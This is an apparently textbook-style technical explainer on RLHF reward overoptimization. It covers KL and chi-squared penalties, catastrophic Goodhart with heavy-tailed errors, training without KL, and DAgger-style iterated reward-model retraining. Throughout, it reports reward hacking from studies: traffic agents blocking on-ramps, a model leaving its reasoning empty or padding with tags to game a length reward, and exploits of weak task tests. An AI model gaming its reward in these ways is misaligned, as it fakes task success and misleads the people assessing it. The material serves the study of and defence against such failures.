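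Some later work moves the reference to stabilize training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) modifies DPO so that the reference follows the policy, either by blending in some of the policy's parameters or by copying all of them at regular intervals. The paper compares this to trust-region methods, which PPO simplifies and which limit each update to a region around the current policy. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so the reference can't be moving in response to new reward data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts moving the reference with removing it, and cites a finding that DPO without a reference is prone to severe degeneration. A moving reference can prevent sudden changes of that kind, but each full copy resets the measured distance to zero, so the policy can still end up far from the starting model.

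## Does the KL penalty prevent overoptimization?

In the most direct test, the KL penalty limited overoptimization but did not raise the best quality the policy reached. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence from the starting policy. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, so they describe the effect as akin to early stopping.

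### The penalty as early stopping

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), peaks at a gold score of 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats. A run that settles at 3 or 15 nats scores about 1.25, and a run that reaches 55 nats has lost all its gains. A penalty that happens to hold the policy near 7.4 nats prevents overoptimization, but so does stopping an unpenalized run there. Either way, engineers have to find the peak by measuring true quality, because the proxy score keeps rising past it.

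Penalized runs also reached a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence. Their gold scores were no higher, so the extra proxy score was all error. The penalty likely has this effect because it discourages changes that add divergence without adding proxy reward, so more of the divergence goes into raising the proxy score. The result is awkward for the simplest form of the distribution-shift explanation, since policies equally far from the starting model had different average errors. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

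PPO limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the starting model only indirectly. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know why. They warn that the result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults.

A later experiment looks more favorable to the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16, and a policy trained with the best KL penalty scored 16.81. But they compared the final policies, and an unpenalized run stopped at its peak might have done as well. They also reported the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and engineers using human preferences can't observe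 the true reward directly.

PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be unsafe for the other. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, while each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a penalty PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 10 nats would therefore allow much more optimization under best-of-n than under PPO.

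### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound on the average error assumes that the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the tails are much heavier. In the paper, the proxy reward U is the true value V plus an error X. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s.

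Their theorem says that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another one with an average as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original as small as we like. To construct it, choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of values above t to c/t for some constant c, and scale down everything else to compensate. Every value above t is at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly

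(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(X > t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so this cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose that P(X > t) = t⁻² for t of at least 1, which gives X an average of 2. At t = 10⁶, the probability of exceeding the threshold is one in a trillion. Raising it to one in 100,000 and scaling down the rest of the distribution to compensate gives a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁵ × log(10⁷) − 10⁻⁵, or 0.00015 nats. Values above t average 2t, or two million, so the change adds about 20 to the average. If the threshold is 10⁹ and the probability is raised to one in 100 million, the average still rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0000002 nats.

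If the error is instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, moving one response in 100,000 to an error above a million would require a KL divergence of about five million nats. By the KL bound, a change of 0.00015 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.017.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem from distributions of numbers to language models. A model builds a response by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished responses therefore corresponds to some policy, and that policy's KL divergence from the base policy is no larger than the divergence between the reward distributions. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and a divergence near zero while its true value is no better than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the name is a little misleading because nearly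 all of the policy's responses are as good as before.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty strength, reward and divergence are more likely to both become very large, which could still improve the true value. They are more worried about a cap on the divergence, or a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, which adjusts the penalty to reach a target divergence. Under a fixed limit, a policy can raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and stay within the limit by giving up some improvement in its ordinary responses.

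To test the controller, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO and a KL target of 0.5 nats. They treated an ordinary reward model as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses were mostly "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows only that this failure can happen under PPO, because the error was artificial and, as they note, clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

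Selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold can fail too. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected responses back to what it was before selection. The proxy reward is the sum of the true value and the error, so a very high proxy reward usually comes from an extreme error, which has the heavier tail, rather than an extreme true value.

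They also simulated best-of-n sampling with random numbers in place of responses. In most cases, the standard deviation of the true value was twice that of the error. With normal errors, the true value kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then began to fall in five of six cases, at around n = 100 or 1,000. These correspond to a KL divergence of only 3.6 and 5.9 nats.

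### Light-tailed errors

If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence does guarantee a small change in the average error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that with light-tailed, independent errors and an unbounded true value, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, so there is no overoptimization in this case.

This is because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent and these weights have finite averages, as they do for normal distributions, the error factor exp(X/β) averages out. The true value V then has the same distribution as if engineers had optimized it directly with the same penalty.

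The result depends mainly on the error being independent of the true value V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V, but the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors. As a result, selecting for ever higher proxy reward raises the average true value only up to a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but with these numbers it is 1, the top of the range where errors occur.

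In the earlier three-response example, every reward is bounded, so no tail is heavy. But the proxy overrates the worst response, so under a weak penalty the policy gives that response almost every time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the curves of Gao and colleagues. Optimizing for a high error may bring out features that people dislike, which would make the error and the true value dependent. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

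### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores for random tokens and the Starling scores for Llama's responses were approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues consider light tails more likely because Llama's responses are much closer than random tokens to what a real starting policy writes.

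Random samples reveal little about extremely rare responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best one had a reward of 2.2377, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The gain in average reward would be tiny for that much divergence. The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, but the rewards it lists give 0.019, and a base reward of −0.3329 instead of the printed 0.3329 would explain the difference.

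These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in today's reward models, but they cover only two models, and the search was incomplete. The tests also measured the proxy reward, while the theorems are about its error. If the proxy reward, which is the sum of the true value and the error, is light-tailed, then both parts usually are too, but not always. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does, because errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

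One suggested remedy for heavy tails is a bounded or light-tailed reward, but this can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, if a stock-trading agent's reward is its profit clipped to a narrow range, a huge loss is penalized no more than a loss at the bottom of that range.

### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared divergence measured over the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. Both changes follow from their definition of reward hacking, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. Earlier work counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was a multiple of the true reward, which almost no real proxy is. Requiring correlation also excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward.

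Their main theorem follows from the chi-squared bound on the average error. Rescale the true reward T and the proxy P so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

P = rT + √(1 − r²) N,

where N is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with T, also with mean 0 and variance 1. By the chi-squared bound, the average of N under a trained policy π can't exceed √χ². Solving for T and taking averages gives

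E_π[T] ≥ (E_π[P] − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

The average of T is the improvement in true reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. If the right side of the bound is positive, the policy's true reward has improved. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, r is 0.92 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.032 in true value, close to the actual gain of 0.036. Unlike the light-tail theorem, this result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

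The bound suggests a penalty proportional to √(1 − r²), but engineers have to estimate r from responses whose true reward they know. A sample of 500 responses from the reference policy in the example would contain no harmful response about 61% of the time. In such a sample, the proxy and true reward would agree perfectly, so the estimate of r would be 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

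The theorem also requires the trained policy to stay within the base policy's support, so it can never reach a state or take an action that has zero probability under the base policy. For a language model this excludes almost nothing, because every string has nonzero probability. The chi-squared term therefore has to keep the policy away from responses that are possible but extremely rare.

A policy can stay close to the base policy in its actions and still reach very different states, as a simulation of glucose control for patients with type 1 diabetes shows. The proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions similar to the base policy's, but after many steps it can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a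 policy reaches each state and takes each action there, giving later steps less weight. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for an ordinary chatbot, because the episode ends after the model writes one response to a prompt. They differ when a model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns, because its early actions affect what it sees later.

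### Why chi-squared instead of KL

Again, w is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log w over the trained policy's responses, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of w − 1. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the first average and 999 to the second, each multiplied by the response's probability under the trained policy. The chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes very rare responses that have become common much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

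This difference matters for heavy tails. In the example with P(X > t) = t⁻², the policy makes certain responses ten million times as likely and gives them one time in 100,000. The KL divergence is 0.00015, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence goes to zero while the chi-squared divergence stays near 100. The chi-squared bound applies to any error with finite variance, including many heavy-tailed ones, but not to the error in this example, which has infinite variance.

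Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the glucose simulation, a traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation, RLHF and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the team trained a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

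| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
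| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty performed far worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the unpenalized cars blocked highway on-ramps, which raised the average speed while other cars waited. Penalizing actions prevented such collapses but did not really improve on the base policy in the glucose and pandemic simulations. Penalizing both states and actions improved results greatly for glucose and slightly for the pandemic.

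The case for chi-squared is weaker than the case for measuring states. In RLHF, its advantage over KL was 0.13, smaller than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs with different seeds. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on states alone scored −10.24, the best result of any penalty. But the chi-squared penalty performed well over a wider range of strengths, which is useful because engineers can't tune the strength against a true reward they don't know.

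The RLHF results are also limited because the reward model that Laidlaw and colleagues treated as the true reward was only a more robust proxy. They didn't train a policy on it because they found that enough optimization could hack it as well.

### Training without a KL penalty

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert says that the KL penalty, already absent from many recipes for reasoning models, is also disappearing from the training of agents (models that use tools over many steps). His examples are GLM-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal.

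The reports on GLM-5 and TMax broadly support him. *GLM-5* (2026) states that its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" in the stage that trains reasoning in mathematics, science, code and tool use, where judge models or evaluation systems mark each answer as a success or failure. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) reward a model only for the outcome of a task, such as whether its work passes a set of tests. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none.

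Both recipes limit a different kind of divergence. Developers usually generate responses with one copy of the model and compute updates with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities. GLM-5 ignores a token in the update if these probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, and TMax uses a similar rule. Lambert argues that in long tasks, training fails because of this mismatch rather than distance from the starting model. Instability in TMax increased when tasks took more than 10 turns and was absent below five. But Ivison and colleagues found that more reliable infrastructure alone could turn a collapse at 300 steps into smooth training to 1,000, so the algorithm doesn't cause every collapse.

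When a program checks the policy's output, the reward has no training data for the policy to drift away from, which removes one reason for the KL penalty. A reward of 0 or 1 is also bounded, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

The penalty can also limit learning with such rewards. In the optimal policy, a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it only 7% of the time with β = 0.5, but 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1. Solving it every time requires a divergence from the starting model of at least log 100, or 4.6 nats. GLM-5 trained on mathematics and science problems that its predecessor rarely or never solved, so a strong penalty would have slowed progress most on those problems.

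Checkable rewards can still be wrong. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to check their automatically generated tasks. It flagged 76.4% of them for tests too weak to enforce the correct solution, and 10.9% for revealing the answer in the starting environment. They then used a model to repair the tasks and dropped those it couldn't fix. Training on the repaired set raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of terminal tasks, from 59.8 to 65.6. They think the model probably improved because it relied less on shortcuts. A KL penalty might have discouraged some of these shortcuts, but it wouldn't have corrected the tests.

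*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that removing the penalty can also lead to catastrophic forgetting, because the objective no longer refers to the starting model. Any policy that always passes the test is then optimal, even if it has lost other abilities.

In two experiments, a very small KL penalty was enough to keep training stable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a strength of 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01, so the penalty can hardly have kept the policy close to the starting model. The model also hacked the reward, sometimes by leaving its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, it sometimes added extra formatting tags instead of more reasoning.

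*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, reports a similar problem in a run without a penalty. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. With a penalty of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and none afterwards, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising. The penalty helped here by preserving exploration early in training, a benefit that doesn't depend on the accuracy of a reward model.

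GLM-5 also has a final training stage that recovers skills weakened by later stages, some of which a KL penalty would have protected. Earlier versions of the model serve as teachers, and the policy's reward for each token is log(π_teacher/π), where π_teacher and π are the probabilities that the teacher and the policy give the token. Maximizing the average of this reward over the policy's own responses minimizes the policy's KL divergence from the teacher. Lambert's statement that GLM-5 removes the KL penalty outright is therefore true of the reasoning stage, but the full recipe still includes a KL objective.

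GLM-5 also has a separate stage for general conversation, where no program can check whether an answer is good. The rewards there combine fixed rules, reward models that give a single score, and language models that write evaluations. According to the report, the developers use both kinds of model because reward models give stable scores but are easier to hack, while written evaluations are more robust but vary more.

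## Why is the reward model retrained on the policy's own outputs?

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reward model's training data. In iterated or online RLHF, engineers instead update that data as the policy changes, by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the policy's newest responses and retraining the reward model on them. Robotics researchers had already faced a similar problem when training machines to imitate people, and had worked out how much this kind of data collection can help.

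### How a copied driver goes wrong

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, engineers record what the expert did in each situation and fit a model that predicts the expert's action. If the expert is a careful driver, the recordings show the car near the middle of the road. The model will occasionally steer a little wrong, and the car will drift toward the edge. Another mistake is more likely there, because the recordings contain no example of how to get back.

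Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, so the bound on the copy's extra cost grows with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations the expert meets. Until its first mistake, the copy meets the same situations as the expert, so the chance that it makes a mistake at some point is at most Tε. After a mistake, the remaining steps cost at most T in total. The copy's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

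For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 100, which is no help, because 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway. The actual damage depends on what follows a mistake. A copy that always recovered at once would make one mistake per run on average. If the first mistake put the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, about 37 of the 100 steps would be bad on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

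T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

The number of mistakes is the same if each slip reverses every later answer until another slip reverses them back. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.5 mistakes for a sequence of 10 items and 28.7 for a sequence of 100, so a sequence ten times as long has about 55 times as many mistakes.

### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues' remedy, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, works as follows.

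1. The expert drives, and engineers record each situation together with the expert's action.
2. Engineers fit a policy to these records.
3. The policy drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the new records to the old ones and fit a new policy to all of them.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, and finally keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

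In an optional version, the expert controls some randomly chosen steps in the early rounds. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

The guarantee comes from online learning, where a learner commits to a model in each round before seeing that round's data. A method has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Fitting each new policy to all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight over N rounds. The average loss of the successive policies, each measured on the situations it reached itself, is then at most ε_N plus a term that shrinks as N grows. At least one policy does as well as the average, so its loss on the situations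 it causes is within the same bound.

To turn this loss into a cost, let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger finds a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most

uTε_N + a constant.

If T = 100, ε_N = 0.01 and the expert can undo any mistake immediately (u = 1), the first term is 1, compared with a bound of 100 for cloning. If a mistake can add a cost of 5 before the expert recovers (u = 5), the first term is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, as in the ditch example, u is about 100 and the bound is no better than for cloning.

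The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which suits the linear models that Ross and colleagues used but not neural networks. It also requires an expert who can label any situation the policy gets into. The easiest condition to overlook is that some single policy must do well in all the situations that the successive policies reached, since otherwise ε_N is large. The unusual situations may be harder than the ordinary ones, so ε_N can exceed the error rate ε that cloning achieved on the expert's own data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revisits the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods like DAgger, and notes that the interactive methods rely on stronger assumptions about the data and access to the expert.

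Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track it could fall off. Cloning got no better with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, per round. Its policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck right against one, a position missing from the expert's data, while DAgger's policy eventually learned to get free. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task where the model read a word letter by letter, and its only effect on its next input was its guess for the previous letter. Cloning got 83.6% of the characters right, and DAgger got 85.5%.

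### The same idea applied to a reward model

RLHF has two learners, the policy and the reward model, and the reward model is the one in the copied driver's position.

| | DAgger | Iterated RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that meets unfamiliar inputs | The driving policy | The reward model |
| Who supplies the labels | The expert driver | People who compare responses |
| Inputs | Situations the car reaches | Responses the policy writes |
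| What changes the inputs | The learner's own actions | Training the policy against the reward model |
| Aggregated data | Situations with the expert's actions | Pairs of responses with people's choices |

New comparisons are especially useful because the optimized policy often gives the responses that the reward model overestimates most. In the earlier three-response example, only about two in 1,000 pairs from the reference policy would compare the overrated harmful response with a different one. After training with β = 0.25, the policy gives the harmful response 11% of the time, and about 197 in 1,000 pairs would include this comparison. People would almost always reject the harmful response, so the new comparisons would provide plenty of evidence for lowering its score when the reward model is retrained.

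Responses that the reward model underrates disappear from the new comparisons. One reason to keep the old comparisons is that they may contain evidence about such responses. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) contrasts DAgger, which trains on every trajectory seen so far, with most reinforcement learning, which trains only on fresh data. RLHF usually combines the two, training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and the policy on its latest responses.

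RLHF differs from DAgger in two ways. First, an optimizer chooses the reward model's inputs, whereas a kart trained with DAgger reaches the edge of the track by accident. This difference alone doesn't invalidate the regret argument, which allows the data to change in any way between rounds, even adversarially. If the argument's conditions held, some reward model in the sequence would predict people's choices well on responses from the policy trained against it.

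The second difference, in the labels, is more serious. When the learner is at the edge of the track, the expert supplies the action that leads back to the middle, whereas a person comparing two padded answers only reports which one is better. A reward model could predict such choices perfectly without learning that a short answer would beat both. Accurate predictions on the new policy's responses therefore don't limit how bad that policy is, so DAgger's bound has no counterpart here. Comparing new responses with older ones helps because the data then include the short answer too. Ziegler and colleagues drew two validation responses from the starting model and two from the current policy for each prompt, so that human labels would show how often the policy beat the starting model.

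The amount of feedback also differs. In DAgger, the expert labels every situation the policy reaches, and the method's guarantee requires more rounds for longer tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

That paper established the basic method of RLHF for neural networks, and it cites neither DAgger nor the earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Christiano and colleagues instead credit research on learning from preferences for their basic approach, especially work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Gao and colleagues don't cite DAgger when they recommend collecting fresh feedback, and neither does the main experimental study of iterated RLHF, discussed below. RLHF researchers therefore seem to have started retraining on the policy's outputs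 independently of DAgger, although missing citations can't prove it. Ross and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that a similar way of aggregating data might work for reinforcement learning, but they were not thinking of learned rewards.

### From continuous questions to batches

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The agent acted and learned from the predicted reward while people compared clips of its behavior and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. Christiano and colleagues requested comparisons most often at the start, then reduced the rate in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. They wanted a good reward model early on, but also one that would adapt as the agent reached new states.

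To test whether it mattered that questions continued throughout training, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that asked them all at the start. A program that knew the true reward answered in place of people, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for most Atari games. This version performed poorly. They explain that the states the agent visits change during training, so a reward model trained only on early behavior captures only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part can produce bizarre behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. They conclude that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

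This is strong evidence that a large shift can ruin a reward model, but it's an extreme case. The agents began by acting randomly, so the early clips showed almost no competent play. A language model already writes reasonable answers after supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model's first comparisons include many of them, so never collecting new data could do much less harm.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues removed part of this problem by first training the agent to imitate human players. They worked with nine games and used up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over training. The reward model kept learning from a buffer that held every comparison. They saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, as in the Atari collapse described earlier, which comes from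 this project.

The frozen reward model had learned from comparisons collected throughout an earlier run, but those comparisons came from the states one agent visited as it learned to play well. A second agent starting from scratch could visit states that the first never had, so the reward model wasn't safe to reuse. Online collection had kept hacking in check because people could correct each new exploit as the current agent found it. Leike and colleagues accordingly describe reward modeling as training the agent "with the user in the loop".

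Ziegler and colleagues brought online collection to language models to prevent a large distribution shift for the reward model, and they tied the number of human labels to the progress of training. With N₀ labels at the start and N in total, the number required before the n-th of 2 million episodes was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²).

If labelers fell behind this schedule, training paused until they caught up. Under the formula, half of the additional labels were due within the first 29% of training and three quarters by the halfway point. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts, so about half of these retrainings also took place in the first 30% of training. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new random final layer and trained it for one pass through all the labels collected so far.

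Online collection was important for summarization but not for the simpler tasks of writing cheerful or descriptive text. One plausible explanation is that the starting model already wrote some cheerful text, so a reward model trained on those samples could still recognize cheerfulness when the policy produced more of it. This result suggests that the need for new labels depends on the task, and that old labels can remain adequate even after the policy moves away from the starting model.

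Tying human labelers to a running training job is awkward, and later projects moved to larger batches. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting a batch of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues updated their preference models and policies about once a week. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that they did this because their preference models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had little data. This is a distribution shift in quality, since the early policies seldom wrote the best responses.

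### A prediction for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much repeated data collection should help. One round that moves the policy a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gives a gold score of d(a − b log d). Suppose engineers split the same distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. Two assumptions are needed. The coefficients a and b have to stay the same in every round, and the distances covered in the rounds have to add up to d. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and k rounds together give

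R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The gain over a single round is b·d·log k. Retraining changes only the b term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. The a term, which includes the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model's scores, stays the same.

The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5, as in the earlier example. In the second column, the total distance is fixed at the value that is best for a single round, equivalent to 7.4 nats. In the last two columns, each round runs to its own peak.

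| Rounds | Gold score at a total of 7.4 nats | Best total distance, in nats | Gold score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 29.6 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 66.5 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 118 | 5.44 |

At a fixed total distance, each additional round helps less than the one before. If engineers instead stop each round at its peak, every round adds the same 1.36 points, and the formula sets no limit on how good the policy can become. This follows from assuming constant coefficients, which makes the tenth reward model as good a guide to further improvement as the first. That seems too optimistic, because better responses are probably harder to tell apart, as Bai and colleagues suggested, and a policy that already answers well has less left to gain.

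The formula also fails when the rounds are very short. Splitting 7.4 nats into 100 rounds gives a predicted score of 7.6, and the prediction keeps growing with the number of rounds because the fitted curve has an infinite slope at zero distance. Gao and colleagues caution that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they don't know the minimum distance at which their curve is valid. They left experiments with several rounds to future work.

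### An experiment with four rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran such experiments on AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better one, and the researchers trained a proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters on the choices. They then optimized a policy against the proxy with 6,000 steps of PPO and a very weak KL penalty. They repeated the cycle four times, with eight random seeds for every method except one, which had four.

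Repeated retraining reduced overoptimization considerably. The first-round policy collapsed about 200 nats from the supervised model, and its gold score became negative. When Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round, the fourth-round policies still had positive gold scores at that distance, however they combined the data. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round. But the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design they tried.

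The first design choice was what to do with the old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the latest 1,000 only, on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, or on all of them. Using all of them worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling did slightly better than using only the latest. By the fourth round, the best method had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000, so some of its advantage probably came from the amount of data and not its variety. The smaller datasets were also below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found in their setup.

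The improvement from using only the latest comparisons is the more informative test of the distribution-shift explanation. In that case, the fourth reward model had as many comparisons as the first and the same kind of labels, but the responses came from a policy that had already gone through three rounds of optimization. It was still a much better guide, especially far from the supervised model. This is good evidence that new data collected near the policy's outputs reduce overoptimization. The evidence would be stronger with a control in which all 4,000 comparisons came from the supervised model, because engineers who plan to collect 4,000 labels need to know whether four rounds work better than one.

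The second choice was how to combine the reward models from all rounds. The options tested were averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging either scores or parameters did no better than using the latest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both improved a great deal, and by the fourth round they nearly matched training on all the data.

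The third choice was where each round's policy should start, which matters most for the k-round formula. Restarting from the supervised model each time was the most reliable, and continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. Policies continued this way overoptimized in the first two rounds and averaged gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their output had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to choose from. A compromise that started each round partway between the previous starting point and the previous final policy improved steadily, but it didn't catch up with a full restart and couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimized most strongly.

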